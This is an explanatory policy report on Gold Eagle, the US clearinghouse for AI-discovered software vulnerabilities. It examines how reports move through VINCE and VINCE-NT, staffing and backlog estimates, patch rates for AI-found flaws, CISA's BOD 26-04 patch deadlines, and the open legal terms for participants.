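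The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the decision partly to criticism after major cyberattacks that allegedly exploited flaws the government had withheld. The NSA runs the secretariat, to which other agencies submit the flaws they discover. According to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, a flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known.

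Many flaws that reach Gold Eagle would meet both conditions. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the vulnerability. It also makes exceptions where agreements with partners or sensitive operations restrict what the government can disclose. The confidentiality terms that companies negotiate with Gold Eagle could therefore affect whether a flaw is disclosed.

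It is less clear how the process applies to a flaw that an outsider reports to get it fixed. The charter covers flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", which seems to include such reports, but its stated focus is on flaws that the government itself discovers. An older version, the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), explicitly applied to flaws "disclosed to the USG by the private sector", as well as to those that the government or its contractors found.

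The government would struggle to keep an outsider's report secret. The order does not stop the finder from also telling the vendor, and most finders contact the vendor or maintainer first. Other people with similar AI tools may find the same flaw within days. According to Jamison, CISA said in August that reports meeting its requirements would open cases in VINCE and that its disclosure programme would keep its established standards. This is the closest officials have come to a public assurance, but it does not mention intelligence use.

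The risk is greater for flaws that Gold Eagle discovers itself. If government staff use Mythos to search a commercial product and find a serious flaw, no outside researcher is waiting for an answer, and the vendor may not know that anyone has looked. Such a flaw would closely fit the charter's definition, and the NSA could argue for keeping it.

An agency could also use a flaw after the vendor has been told about it, because the flaw still works against unpatched computers during the weeks it takes the vendor to write a patch and operators to install it. The equities process determines whether the government discloses a vulnerability, so a decision to disclose would not necessarily prevent intelligence agencies from using it in the meantime.

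K&L Gates noted that centres like the Software Engineering Institute must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, and the institute's sponsor is the department that contains the NSA. This does not mean that the institute hands over every vulnerability report, but the firm raised the disclosure duty as a question companies should consider before they submit confidential information.

Neither the White House release nor the published accounts of the July briefing mention the equities process. Officials have not publicly promised that agencies will use Gold Eagle's reports only for defence. Such a promise would deny the NSA some opportunities, but it would give companies and researchers a clearer reason to trust a clearinghouse that involves an intelligence agency.

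## How a report moves through Gold Eagle, August and September 2026

On August 14, a month after the launch, CISA published the first official description of how Gold Eagle works. The fact sheet, apparently the same document that lawyers call CISA's clearinghouse guidance, describes software for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". Deduplication means merging reports of the same flaw.

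Paul Ruggiero, an editor and content strategist at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, gave the other main account. He told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in reports at the scale AI produces them, then use "automation and AI to analyze and prioritize reports" for CERT/CC, which would consider them for coordinated disclosure.

The two accounts differ on where the early steps happen. CISA described Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE that screens reports before they become cases. Ruggiero said VINCE does the screening, and GovCIO Media & Research placed Gold Eagle inside VINCE. All three may have been describing one connected system. CISA's account settles a disagreement between law firms in July. Reports go from Gold Eagle to VINCE, as K&L Gates had written. Steptoe had told its clients the reverse.

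Neither CISA nor the institute has explained how the software carries out each step. Existing disclosure practice gives a reasonable idea of what it has to do, but applying that practice to Gold Eagle is an inference.

### Intake

CISA called Gold Eagle "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale". Jamison said the agency created it because the growing number of flaws found by AI required tools beyond VINCE.

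In early August, McDonald Hopkins thought it unclear whether Gold Eagle would be open to all organisations or only to government and critical infrastructure. By September 9, the Federal Transit Administration had told public transit agencies about Gold Eagle in a notice carried in APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026). The notice invited interested industry partners to email CISA "to get started", so CISA was probably arranging access with each organisation individually.

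Everyone else could keep using VINCE, the older route. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA's advice: "For traditional vulnerability disclosure, continue to use VINCE." CERT/CC accepted reports there from people with or without an account, according to its welcome page, *VINCE*.

The advice makes most sense if "traditional" refers to the number of reports and the help the sender needs. It can't usefully mean flaws found without AI, since nearly everyone reporting to curl was using AI by April. On this reading, a researcher with one finding should use VINCE even if a model found the flaw, because they may need help reaching a vendor or agreeing on a publication date. A company whose models have produced 500 findings should use Gold Eagle, because it first needs someone to sort them.

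Wiley's lawyers explain that Gold Eagle takes reports of weaknesses in software, and that an organisation under attack should still report the break-in through the existing incident-reporting channels.

A useful vulnerability report normally names the product and affected version, gives steps to reproduce the failure, and explains what an attacker would gain. At high volume, the sender would also need to put these details in fixed fields so that software could compare reports without interpreting prose.

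### Deduplication

CISA intends Gold Eagle to reduce duplicate reports but has not explained how it recognises them. The usual first check, a search of CVE entries and old cases, catches only flaws already on record. To tell whether two new reports describe the same flaw, an analyst has to compare the root causes, the underlying mistakes in the code.

Suppose a program copies a file's name into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the name's length. One report describes a crash when a user opens an archive, and another describes a crash when a user previews an email attachment. The same missing check causes both crashes. An analyst can test this by adding the check and rerunning the demonstration from each report. If both crashes disappear, the reports probably describe one vulnerability.

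Software can find possible duplicates by grouping reports that name the same product, version and function. A person or an AI model can then compare the code. Missing a duplicate wastes an analyst's time, but merging two separate flaws is worse, because the vendor may fix one and close the case without fixing the other. A cautious system would keep every original report and test its demonstration of the flaw against the finished patch.

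It should also count the duplicates. If five teams independently find a flaw within a week, attackers are more likely to find it too, so the flaw may deserve a higher rank.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt, says duplicate scanning takes up time analysts could spend on fixes. Merging reports saves only part of that time because the scanning has already happened. Gold Eagle also can't recognise a duplicate in a maintainer's private inbox until somebody contacts the maintainer.

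### Validation

A senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle was already validating vulnerabilities. Officials have not explained how much of this work people do and how much software does.

An analyst normally installs the affected version on an isolated machine, follows the reporter's steps and checks whether the failure occurs. The analyst then decides whether an attacker could gain anything from it. A program that crashes when its own user opens a damaged file may just have a bug, but if a stranger can crash it over the internet, the flaw is usually a vulnerability. Software can do much of the work of reproducing the failure, particularly for memory errors, but judging what an attacker could gain is harder to automate.

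CISA's existing process relies heavily on vendors to validate reports. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory ask the vendor to confirm the researcher's claim, according to Bean. If necessary, the laboratory's testing unit assesses the technical impact. The unit also steps in when a vendor or researcher doesn't cooperate, and it can test patches and workarounds.

If Gold Eagle confirms flaws before it contacts vendors, it will take over work that vendors do now, which would help volunteer maintainers most. But it would have to obtain and run every affected product. This is easy for an open-source library but difficult for a power station's controller, because the analyst may need the physical equipment.

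### Ranking

Ruggiero's account and the White House announcement both include ranking, but it isn't one of the three functions in CISA's definition of Gold Eagle. CISA advises organisations that have to deal with the reports to "automate prioritization wherever possible", but this advice doesn't show which criteria Gold Eagle uses.

Gold Eagle may well use a version of SSVC, CISA's decision tree for judging how urgent a flaw is. The tree's first question is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Most newly discovered flaws have no known exploitation, so their ranking in Gold Eagle would depend mostly on the remaining questions.

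Two unexploited flaws might each let an attacker automate the attack and gain total control. If one is in a photo-gallery program whose failure would have low consequences, the tree's recommendation is to patch it on the normal schedule. If the other is in remote-access software that water utilities use, its failure would have high consequences, so the recommendation is to patch it sooner. If the NSA learned that a foreign group was already using the second flaw, the recommendation would become to act as soon as possible. CISA designed the tree for deciding when to install patches, so Gold Eagle would have to adapt it to decide which reports analysts should open first.

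CISA was already moving towards ranking by risk elsewhere. It issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, telling federal agencies to prioritise flaws by the risk they pose in practice. It then decided to end its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on September 28 (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security doubted that a central body could do this well. *All that Glitters is Not Patched*, which she wrote soon after the launch, argues that at least two of the directive's four criteria depend on the organisation applying them, so a clearinghouse could not give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency the same patching order and be right for all three.

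This is a strong argument against a single national list of what to install first. It is a weaker argument against using a national ranking to decide which reports CERT/CC should take up, because that decision needs only a rough estimate of the harm across the country.

### Hand-over for disclosure

A report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE. Ruggiero spoke of "potential" disclosure, which suggests that CERT/CC can still turn down a report after Gold Eagle screens it. CERT/CC's criteria for taking a case include whether the parties would benefit from an outside mediator and whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous.

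CISA said its disclosure programme would keep its established standards, so an accepted case should follow the usual procedure. An analyst at Idaho National Laboratory negotiates a disclosure date, taking into account the time the vendor needs, the researcher's planned publication date and the time users need to install the patch. The vendor and the researcher both review the advisory before CISA publishes it.

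This procedure works best when the reporter can answer questions and help test the fix. A company that submits hundreds of reports written by a model may not have enough staff to do that for each one. Gold Eagle's engineers could do this work instead, but CISA has not announced that they will.

Another problem is that when CERT/CC declines a valid report, its policy leaves that report to the finder. A company that sent Gold Eagle a large batch could get much of the work back, though Gold Eagle would have removed the duplicates.

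### The missing search for flaws

Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse that discovers vulnerabilities and coordinates who scans which software. In July, the White House promised that Gold Eagle would "reduce duplicative scanning efforts", and the senior official said that Anthropic's Mythos would help look for flaws. CISA's August description begins with a report from someone else and covers neither discovery nor the coordination of scanning.

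CISA may have described only its own software, and other agencies may have been running the search. CISA also has some experience of finding flaws itself. Bean lists its own vulnerability analysis, information collected from open sources and direct reports as the main ways the disclosure programme learns of vulnerabilities. But CISA's August account contains no evidence that Gold Eagle had started searching for flaws with AI models, which suggests that the system only handled reports at that point and that discovery was still planned.

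### VINCE-NT and the role left to CERT/CC

On September 17, CISA stopped using CERT/CC's platform for new reports, opened VINCE-NT ("New Technology"), and asked organisations to submit reports there from then on. CISA's disclosure team owns and manages the new platform and can connect it more closely to the agency's internal tools, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026).

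CISA promised clearer reporting fields, better sorting of urgent cases, and built-in tools for secure messages and files. VINCE-NT also partly automates the publishing of advisories and collects more detailed case statistics. Its records of affected products follow the CVE format and a standard for machine-readable advisories more closely, French reported. This should make it easier for an operator's software to match an advisory to the products the operator uses.

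CISA planned to move active cases to VINCE-NT over the following weeks. A coordinator would tell the participants in each case when it would move. Old, inactive cases stayed on the original VINCE.

CERT/CC still coordinates cases of its own. On November 16 it published a note, *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), about a mistake in several vendors' programs. The programs compared file names byte by byte to protect certain files, but Apple's file system can treat "ß" and "ss" as the same. An attacker with access to the computer could use the alternative spelling to get past the check and overwrite a protected file. Several vendors issued patches and CVE identifiers for their own products. CERT/CC's website also still had its own reporting form and a link to VINCE.

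Gold Eagle's reports probably go to VINCE-NT, where CISA now runs its cases. In August, CISA said that it would "create new tooling that supports the core VINCE platform" and that reports screened by Gold Eagle would open VINCE cases. The connection to VINCE-NT is an inference, because neither French nor Poireault mentions Gold Eagle.

The July briefing supports this. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described an intake platform and a separate hub for coordination and secure sharing. The Record gave the hub's name as "VINTS". VINCE-NT's web address contains "vincent". If Cairncross pronounced the name that way, reporters could have misheard it, and he may have been describing VINCE-NT two months before it opened.

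The change leaves it unclear who now handles Gold Eagle's cases. Ruggiero said in August that the reports would go to CERT/CC, but CISA's own team may have taken over some of them since September. One concern K&L Gates raised at the launch was that the Software Engineering Institute must disclose its affairs to the Department of War. If CISA has taken over some cases, that concern would apply only to those CERT/CC still coordinates.

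### How many analysts 1,000 reports would require

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford to employ enough analysts for a programme as large as Gold Eagle. Unless that changed, reports could wait weeks or months for an analyst.

Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports a week and 40 percent are duplicates, which leaves 600. If 30 percent of those are invalid, 420 real vulnerabilities remain. If each analyst can take on 20 new cases a week, spending two hours on each, the programme needs 21 analysts. Different assumptions would change that number considerably.

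| Assumption | New cases a week | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes all duplicate and invalid reports | 420 | 21 |
| Software removes only the duplicates | 600 | 30 |
| Software removes nothing | 1,000 | 50 |
| Software removes both, but an analyst can take on only 5 cases a week | 420 | 84 |
| Software removes both, and analysts take only the most important fifth | 84 | 5 |

Two hours per case is probably too little. An analyst can read a report and contact the vendor in that time, but the case then stays open for weeks while the vendor writes a patch. If cases stay open for 45 days, CERT/CC's normal limit, 420 new cases a week add up to 2,700 open cases at any time, or about 129 for each of the 21 analysts.

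With only ten analysts, the programme could take on 200 cases a week, and the backlog would grow by 220. After six weeks, 1,320 cases would be waiting. If analysts took them in order, a new report would wait about 46 days before anyone looked at it, so CERT/CC's deadline would normally pass before the vendor heard about the flaw.

A volume of 1,000 reports a week is plausible. Anthropic disclosed about 3,500 vulnerabilities between May 22 and November 2, or roughly 150 a week, so seven companies with similar output would together exceed 1,000. But they might not send their findings to Gold Eagle, because companies can report directly to maintainers, as Anthropic does.

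Officials have not published Gold Eagle's weekly volume or number of analysts, so Moussouris's claim is hard to verify. But the example suggests that she is right to worry if Gold Eagle tries to handle everything. Automation could help analysts take on more cases, but someone still has to negotiate with vendors. Choosing fewer cases would save far more work than removing duplicates more accurately. Moussouris similarly told the government not to "boil the ocean" and to build up its capacity deliberately.

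She also recommended measuring how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often bugs return, before and after such a programme starts. Otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. CISA could provide part of this evidence by publishing the case statistics in VINCE-NT.

### Flaws that Gold Eagle never hears about

Moussouris objected that outsiders will scan whatever they want. This is a weaker objection to the system CISA described in August than to the one the order called for, because Gold Eagle can merge two reports without controlling who did the scanning. She also expected a modest benefit for participants, who might waste less computing power scanning the same targets.

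Gold Eagle's coverage may also be limited because most people report a flaw to the vendor or maintainer first. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc did not expect Gold Eagle to change that. He saw it as "a place you go when you know something needs national coordination."

For many flaws this is the right order. The vendor has to write the patch anyway, so sending a report about a single product through Gold Eagle could just add a delay. A coordinator is more useful when many vendors share a flaw or the vendor doesn't answer. The staffing problem would also be easier to manage if few reports went through Gold Eagle.

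It would make the ranking less reliable, though, because Gold Eagle can't compare the flaws in its queue with more serious ones it doesn't know about. Lorenc and others who run the private clearinghouses hoped to work with the government, and he expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order." Such a flowchart could fill some of the gaps if it showed vendors when to alert Gold Eagle to flaws reported directly to them.

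### Whether validation is still the bottleneck

Lorenc considered the worry about validation outdated, but Moussouris wrote that validating and fixing flaws was "still largely human work". She pointed out that Anthropic relied on people to check its findings, and that maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 bugs it had reported.

Report quality varies so much between sources that both can be right. Outside firms judged 94 percent of the Anthropic findings they reviewed to be real. If the 600 reports left after deduplication were that reliable, about 565 would become cases, and the programme would need 29 analysts instead of 21. But the curl team confirms only about 15 percent of the reports it receives as vulnerabilities. At that rate, five analysts could handle the 90 resulting cases, but somebody would first have to reject the other 510.

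Gold Eagle needs good validation if it accepts reports from everyone. If it mainly works with a few AI companies that check their findings carefully, validation matters less and the later steps become the bottleneck.

Moussouris thought many organisations lacked a working process for those later steps. She wrote that a clearinghouse without one is like "an organism without a digestive system". As an example, she cited *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA, the NSA and foreign agencies issued in the week of the launch. She criticised the guide for omitting an international standard, which she had co-written, on how an organisation should investigate and repair flaws internally. Even carefully checked reports will pile up if the vendors who receive them have no such process.

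### The risk of a central store

Moussouris warned that keeping many unpatched flaws in one place would make that place a more attractive target for hackers than a thousand organisations.

Organisations that handle vulnerability reports sometimes have security failures themselves. DIVD CSIRT, the response team of a Dutch vulnerability disclosure institute, lists a 2026 hack of the institute that involved AI agents. According to Moussouris, keys to some of CISA's Amazon cloud services were exposed in a public code repository for six months.

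This risk predates Gold Eagle. CERT/CC's original charter already made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, according to its *CVD Guide*. VINCE uses accounts and access controls to limit who can see a case, and it encrypts the connection. CISA described VINCE-NT as more secure, but did not answer SC Media's questions about the improvements before French's article appeared.

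Moussouris advised strict access controls and planning for a break-in. Taking fewer cases would also limit the damage from one. With 420 new cases a week, each open for 45 days, a thief could find details of 2,700 flaws. If Gold Eagle took only the most important fifth and deleted the other reports after passing them on, the thief could find 540. Those would be the most dangerous flaws, so the harm would fall by less than the number of flaws.

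## From a confirmed flaw to an installed patch

After someone confirms a flaw, the software's maker still has to write a patch and operators have to install it. Gold Eagle can ask them to do this but, as SC Media noted, cannot order them to.

### The repair of a flaw in wolfSSL

wolfSSL is an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents a device checks to make sure it has reached the genuine website. An attacker with a forged certificate could run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to its visitors. wolfSSL's developers had patched the flaw by May 22, 2026, according to Anthropic.

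A patch like this needs careful testing because it has to reject forged certificates and still accept genuine ones. If it rejected genuine certificates, devices would be unable to connect to websites they depend on.

After the new version of the library is released, the devices that use the old one still have to be updated. A router maker, for example, has usually copied one version of a library into the router's built-in software. The company has to add the new version, test the whole product and publish its own update. If the library came inside a component from another supplier, that supplier has to update the component first. Finally, the router's owner has to install the router maker's update.

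Operators can find affected products more easily if vendors give them a software bill of materials, a list of each product's components. Without one, they have to wait for each vendor to tell them which products are affected, as many did with Log4j.

| Step | Who has to act | What Gold Eagle could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Write and test the patch | The vendor or maintainer | Steps to reproduce the failure, a proposed patch, help from engineers |
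| Add the patch to other products | The makers of those products | Early notice that their products contain the component |
| Install the update | The operator | Advice on urgency, and a workaround if there is one |

Mayer Brown noted that the White House had not explained how Gold Eagle would handle third-party components, equipment already in use, or operators with few resources.

### How many AI-found flaws had a patch

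Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on repairs. They cover flaws that its models found in open-source software. They exclude flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found in their own products. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and Coopersmith, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Date and severity | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
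|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, high or critical | 530 | 75 | 14% | 455 |
| May 22, all | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2, all | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled between May and November, but the number without a known patch nearly tripled. Maintainers had only recently learned of some of those flaws, since Anthropic was still sending out reports at the end of October. It normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

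New reports explain only part of the backlog. Maintainers had received the first 1,596 reports more than five months before the November count. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60 percent of the early reports would still have had no known patch.

The true share may be somewhat higher. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. The May total may also have included some duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found that many of its reports were duplicates and removed them from the November totals.

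In May, Anthropic said high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it makes the process look faster than it was. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws.

Companies can patch their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing code, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic said the difference was largely because these companies did not have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure.

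None of these figures measures how many users have installed a fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the original project releases a fix, and cautions that users may not have installed it widely.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

In March 2026, Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, estimated that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. Jurgen Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, took this to mean that attackers were routinely exploiting flaws before vendors released patches. Exploitation began an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

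*The find-fix asymmetry*, by the pseudonymous blogger xm4ch1ne (2026), explains that the measurement is the time from the patch to the first observed attack. It is negative when the attack came first. Because the result is an average, a few flaws that attackers used long before a patch can outweigh many that they used afterwards.

Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws 49 days before the patch and seven others 11 days after it. The average time from patch to first attack is minus seven days, even though operators had 11 days to install the patch for seven of the ten flaws.

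The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploited, so it is not a guide to what will happen to a typical flaw found by AI. The 2025 data predate Mythos Preview, and Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches. The estimate shows how serious zero-days had already become, but it is not evidence that AI had made attackers faster.

Patches remain useful after attacks begin. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups used the Microsoft flaw before there was a patch, and three more used it afterwards. An operator who installed the patch promptly could have kept out the later groups.

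Many operators are slow to install patches. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to fix one completely was 43 days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites these figures from Verizon's annual breach report. Tenable sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

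Gold Eagle could reduce the danger from zero-days by finding flaws before attackers do. Faster validation would do little about flaws that attackers use only after a patch comes out, because most of the delay is in installing the patch.

### What a patch reveals

Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If the only change is a new check on the length of a file's name, an attacker can guess that a very long name will make the old version fail. The attacker then writes an exploit and looks for computers that still run the old version.

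This comparison used to take skill and time. By August 2026, attackers could use AI to produce exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch to publish the details of a flaw. During that time, attackers don't have Anthropic's explanation, but they can still get the patch, and in open-source software anyone can read the changed lines.

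Infrastructure operators would therefore benefit from a warning before the patch becomes public. They could schedule staff, find the affected machines and perhaps apply a workaround. But each additional recipient might leak the warning or have it stolen from their inbox.

If each recipient had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the warning, the risk of a leak would be about 1 percent with 10 operators, 10 percent with 100, and 63 percent with 1,000. The leak rate is invented, but the example shows why a group small enough to keep a secret leaves out most hospitals and water utilities.

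Removing technical details from the warning helps only a little, because an instruction to block a certain type of network traffic to a certain product still gives an attacker a good idea of where to look.

When to warn operators depends on what attackers already know and what operators can do. If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy protects few people and Gold Eagle should warn operators widely. If nobody is known to be using it and there is no workaround, an early warning mostly adds risk, because operators can do little except prepare. The hardest case is when attackers don't seem to know about the flaw but operators could protect themselves with a workaround. Gold Eagle would then have to weigh the damage an attack could do against the number of operators it needed to tell.

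### Industrial equipment and unsupported software

Power companies and hospitals often have to delay a patch because installing it requires downtime. A patch can also set off a chain of failures in connected systems, according to Claroty's *Value of Gold Eagle Vulnerability Clearinghouse is Coordination*. Claroty sells security products for industrial and medical equipment.

These operators use compensating controls, measures that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Suppose a water pump's controller accepts commands from any computer on the utility's network. The utility could block every connection except the one from its engineers' workstation, so an attacker would first have to take over that workstation. The flaw would remain until engineers could install the patch during the next planned shutdown.

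Some controls interrupt the service they are meant to protect. Cerrudo (2026) reported in *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* that critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, forced European government websites offline in October. A government can suspend a website for a few days more easily than a hospital can switch off its patient monitors.

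Unsupported software is harder to protect because its maker no longer issues patches. Operators can replace it, isolate it, or find someone else to adapt a newer patch to the old version. Lightwell and Athena adapt patches in this way for open-source packages. Usually only the vendor has a closed product's source code, so operators may have to isolate or replace the product.

Claroty pointed out that the White House announcement did not mention how quickly vendors should produce patches or who would test them on industrial equipment. Idaho National Laboratory can already test patches for CISA, so Gold Eagle would not have to start from nothing.

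### Rural hospitals and community banks

The small operators that the executive order singled out for help may be able to take a system offline for an hour but have nobody to install the patch. At a rural hospital, the person who reads a warning may also be responsible for every computer in the building.

Many small organisations pay an outside company to maintain their computers remotely. Updating that company's tool can protect hundreds of customers, but a flaw in it can expose them all. In November, N-able, which makes one of these tools, briefly disabled access to it after an independent researcher warned of critical flaws. The researcher had published exploits during a dispute over disclosure, and N-able issued an urgent patch (Jones, 2026, *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat*).

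Gold Eagle could probably help more small operators by working with these service companies and toolmakers than by contacting each hospital or bank. It would also have to trust fewer people with an early warning.

### CISA's directive of June 10

CISA can order one group of operators to install patches. On June 10, 2026, eight days after Trump signed the executive order, it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. This was most likely one of the directives the order required by July 2. CISA official Chris Butera described the directive's purpose in almost the same words as the order.

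The directive replaces two earlier ones, including BOD 22-01, which had created the catalog of exploited flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for each flaw on four questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from outside the agency's network?
- Is the flaw in the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give total or only partial control of the system?

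The answers lead to one of five deadlines, which Tenable summarised.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Known exploitation and total control | 3 days, with a check for signs of a break-in |
| No known exploitation, but a publicly exposed system, an automatable attack and total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws with known exploitation, and some serious flaws without it | 14 days |
| Lower-risk cases, such as an automatable attack that gives partial control of an internal system | 60 days |
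| None of the four risk factors | The next major upgrade |

Butera gave reporters a simpler rule: a flaw with three or more of the four risk factors needs a patch within three days. Under Tenable's stricter reading, known exploitation and total control are enough by themselves.

The deadline gets longer if an agency takes the system off the public internet, and shorter if CISA adds the flaw to its catalog. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance recommends that agencies decide within two hours of a listing whether they need to look for a break-in, and finish a report on it within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

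Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the full set of deadlines. Before that date, CISA was already demanding quick patches for individual flaws. *CISA Warns Agencies to Patch Actively Exploited Oracle WebLogic Proxy Flaw* (Waqas, 2026) reported on August 26 that agencies had until August 27 to patch an exploited Oracle flaw. In October, CISA set a deadline of Thursday the 29th for exploited PHP flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

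The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. It exempts national security systems and some systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate, and it applies to contractors only through their contracts. Hospitals, banks and utilities do not have to follow it, though CISA (2026) recommended its approach to any organisation. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, passed it on to utilities the next day in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026).

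Lawyers at Wiley called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them. Butera was confident that agencies could meet the three-day deadline, and said CISA had rejected a 24-hour one. In AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, he said that 1 percent of flaws needed a patch within three days and more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Tenable attributes these percentages to an initial analysis of one large agency, so other agencies may have more urgent work.

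BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress on repairs but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, as SecurityWeek noted.

The directive could still require federal agencies to act on some of Gold Eagle's findings. When a flaw receives a CVE identifier, CISA publishes answers to every question except the one about public exposure. Federal agencies could therefore face a three-day deadline for a newly published flaw even if nobody has exploited it. Small operators could use the same answers and would only have to work out which of their systems outsiders can reach.

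This partly answers Moussouris, who argued that two or three of the four criteria depend on the organisation. But none of the questions is about what would happen if the system failed, so a hospital that followed them might patch its public website before a machine that keeps patients alive.

### What Gold Eagle could add

The security experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August were more hopeful about Gold Eagle's role in repairs than about its scanning or validation. They thought it could use intelligence to set priorities, advise operators who cannot patch, and tell more people about existing fixes.

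Intelligence would be most useful when two flaws look equally serious, but officials may not be able to explain why one should come first without revealing their source. Developers and operators would then have to trust the ranking, and Gold Eagle would need a record of good advice to earn that trust.

For industrial operators, advice on compensating controls may be more useful than another warning to install a patch, but it has to be specific. "Isolate affected devices" is little help to a utility that doesn't know which connections its pumps need. CISA could work that out once with the equipment's maker and send the answer to every utility that has the same model.

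Telling people about existing fixes is the easiest of the three to do well. Once a fix is public, Gold Eagle can announce it to everyone without keeping a secret or recruiting members. It could also tell users of old, unsupported versions of open-source packages about patches that other users have written, which they might otherwise never hear about. Some of these patches would still not be freely available, because companies such as IBM sell access to theirs.

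Gold Eagle could also press software makers to release patches more often. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "our patch management has to speed way up." But more frequent releases give operators more updates to test and install, so they help most when vendors also make installation easy.

Better information will not give a volunteer maintainer more time or a rural hospital more staff. Moussouris proposed that governments pay open-source maintainers, consider making commercial vendors legally liable for their software, and require companies to spend part of their profits on the open-source libraries they use. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic says it supports Akrites and Gold Eagle and has offered $35 million in credits for its models to help secure open-source software. The credits could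 help maintainers write and test patches, but do not pay for their time.

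## Terms of participation and legal exposure, July to December 2026

A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle also gives the government a dated record of what it knew. Gold Eagle's terms partly determine whether a regulator or an opposing lawyer could use that record against the company, but officials do not appear to have published those terms by early December 2026. The company's exposure also depends on a 2015 law that was due to expire on December 11.

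### What participants would agree to

Mayer Brown read the executive order as calling for three groups of participants. Each has different questions to settle before joining.

| Participant | Expected contribution | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Test software with their models | May they still send findings directly to vendors and publish on their own schedule? |
| Software makers | Write patches | Must they meet a deadline, and may they warn their own customers? |
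| Critical infrastructure operators | Install the patches | Which findings will they receive, and must they act on them? |

Officials have publicly answered few of these questions since the firm raised most of them in July. CISA's August fact sheet described the software but not the conditions for using it. On September 3, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still suggested that contract terms might protect participants, which implies that Wiley's lawyers had not seen any such terms. The government keeps the list of participants private, so it may also have signed private agreements with individual companies.

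CISA said Gold Eagle would supplement private and community efforts rather than replace them, according to GovCIO Media & Research, so a software company can keep its own disclosure programme. K&L Gates expected conflicts over timing. If a vendor has promised a researcher that it will publish a flaw after 90 days, and Gold Eagle wants the flaw kept secret for longer, the vendor cannot satisfy both.

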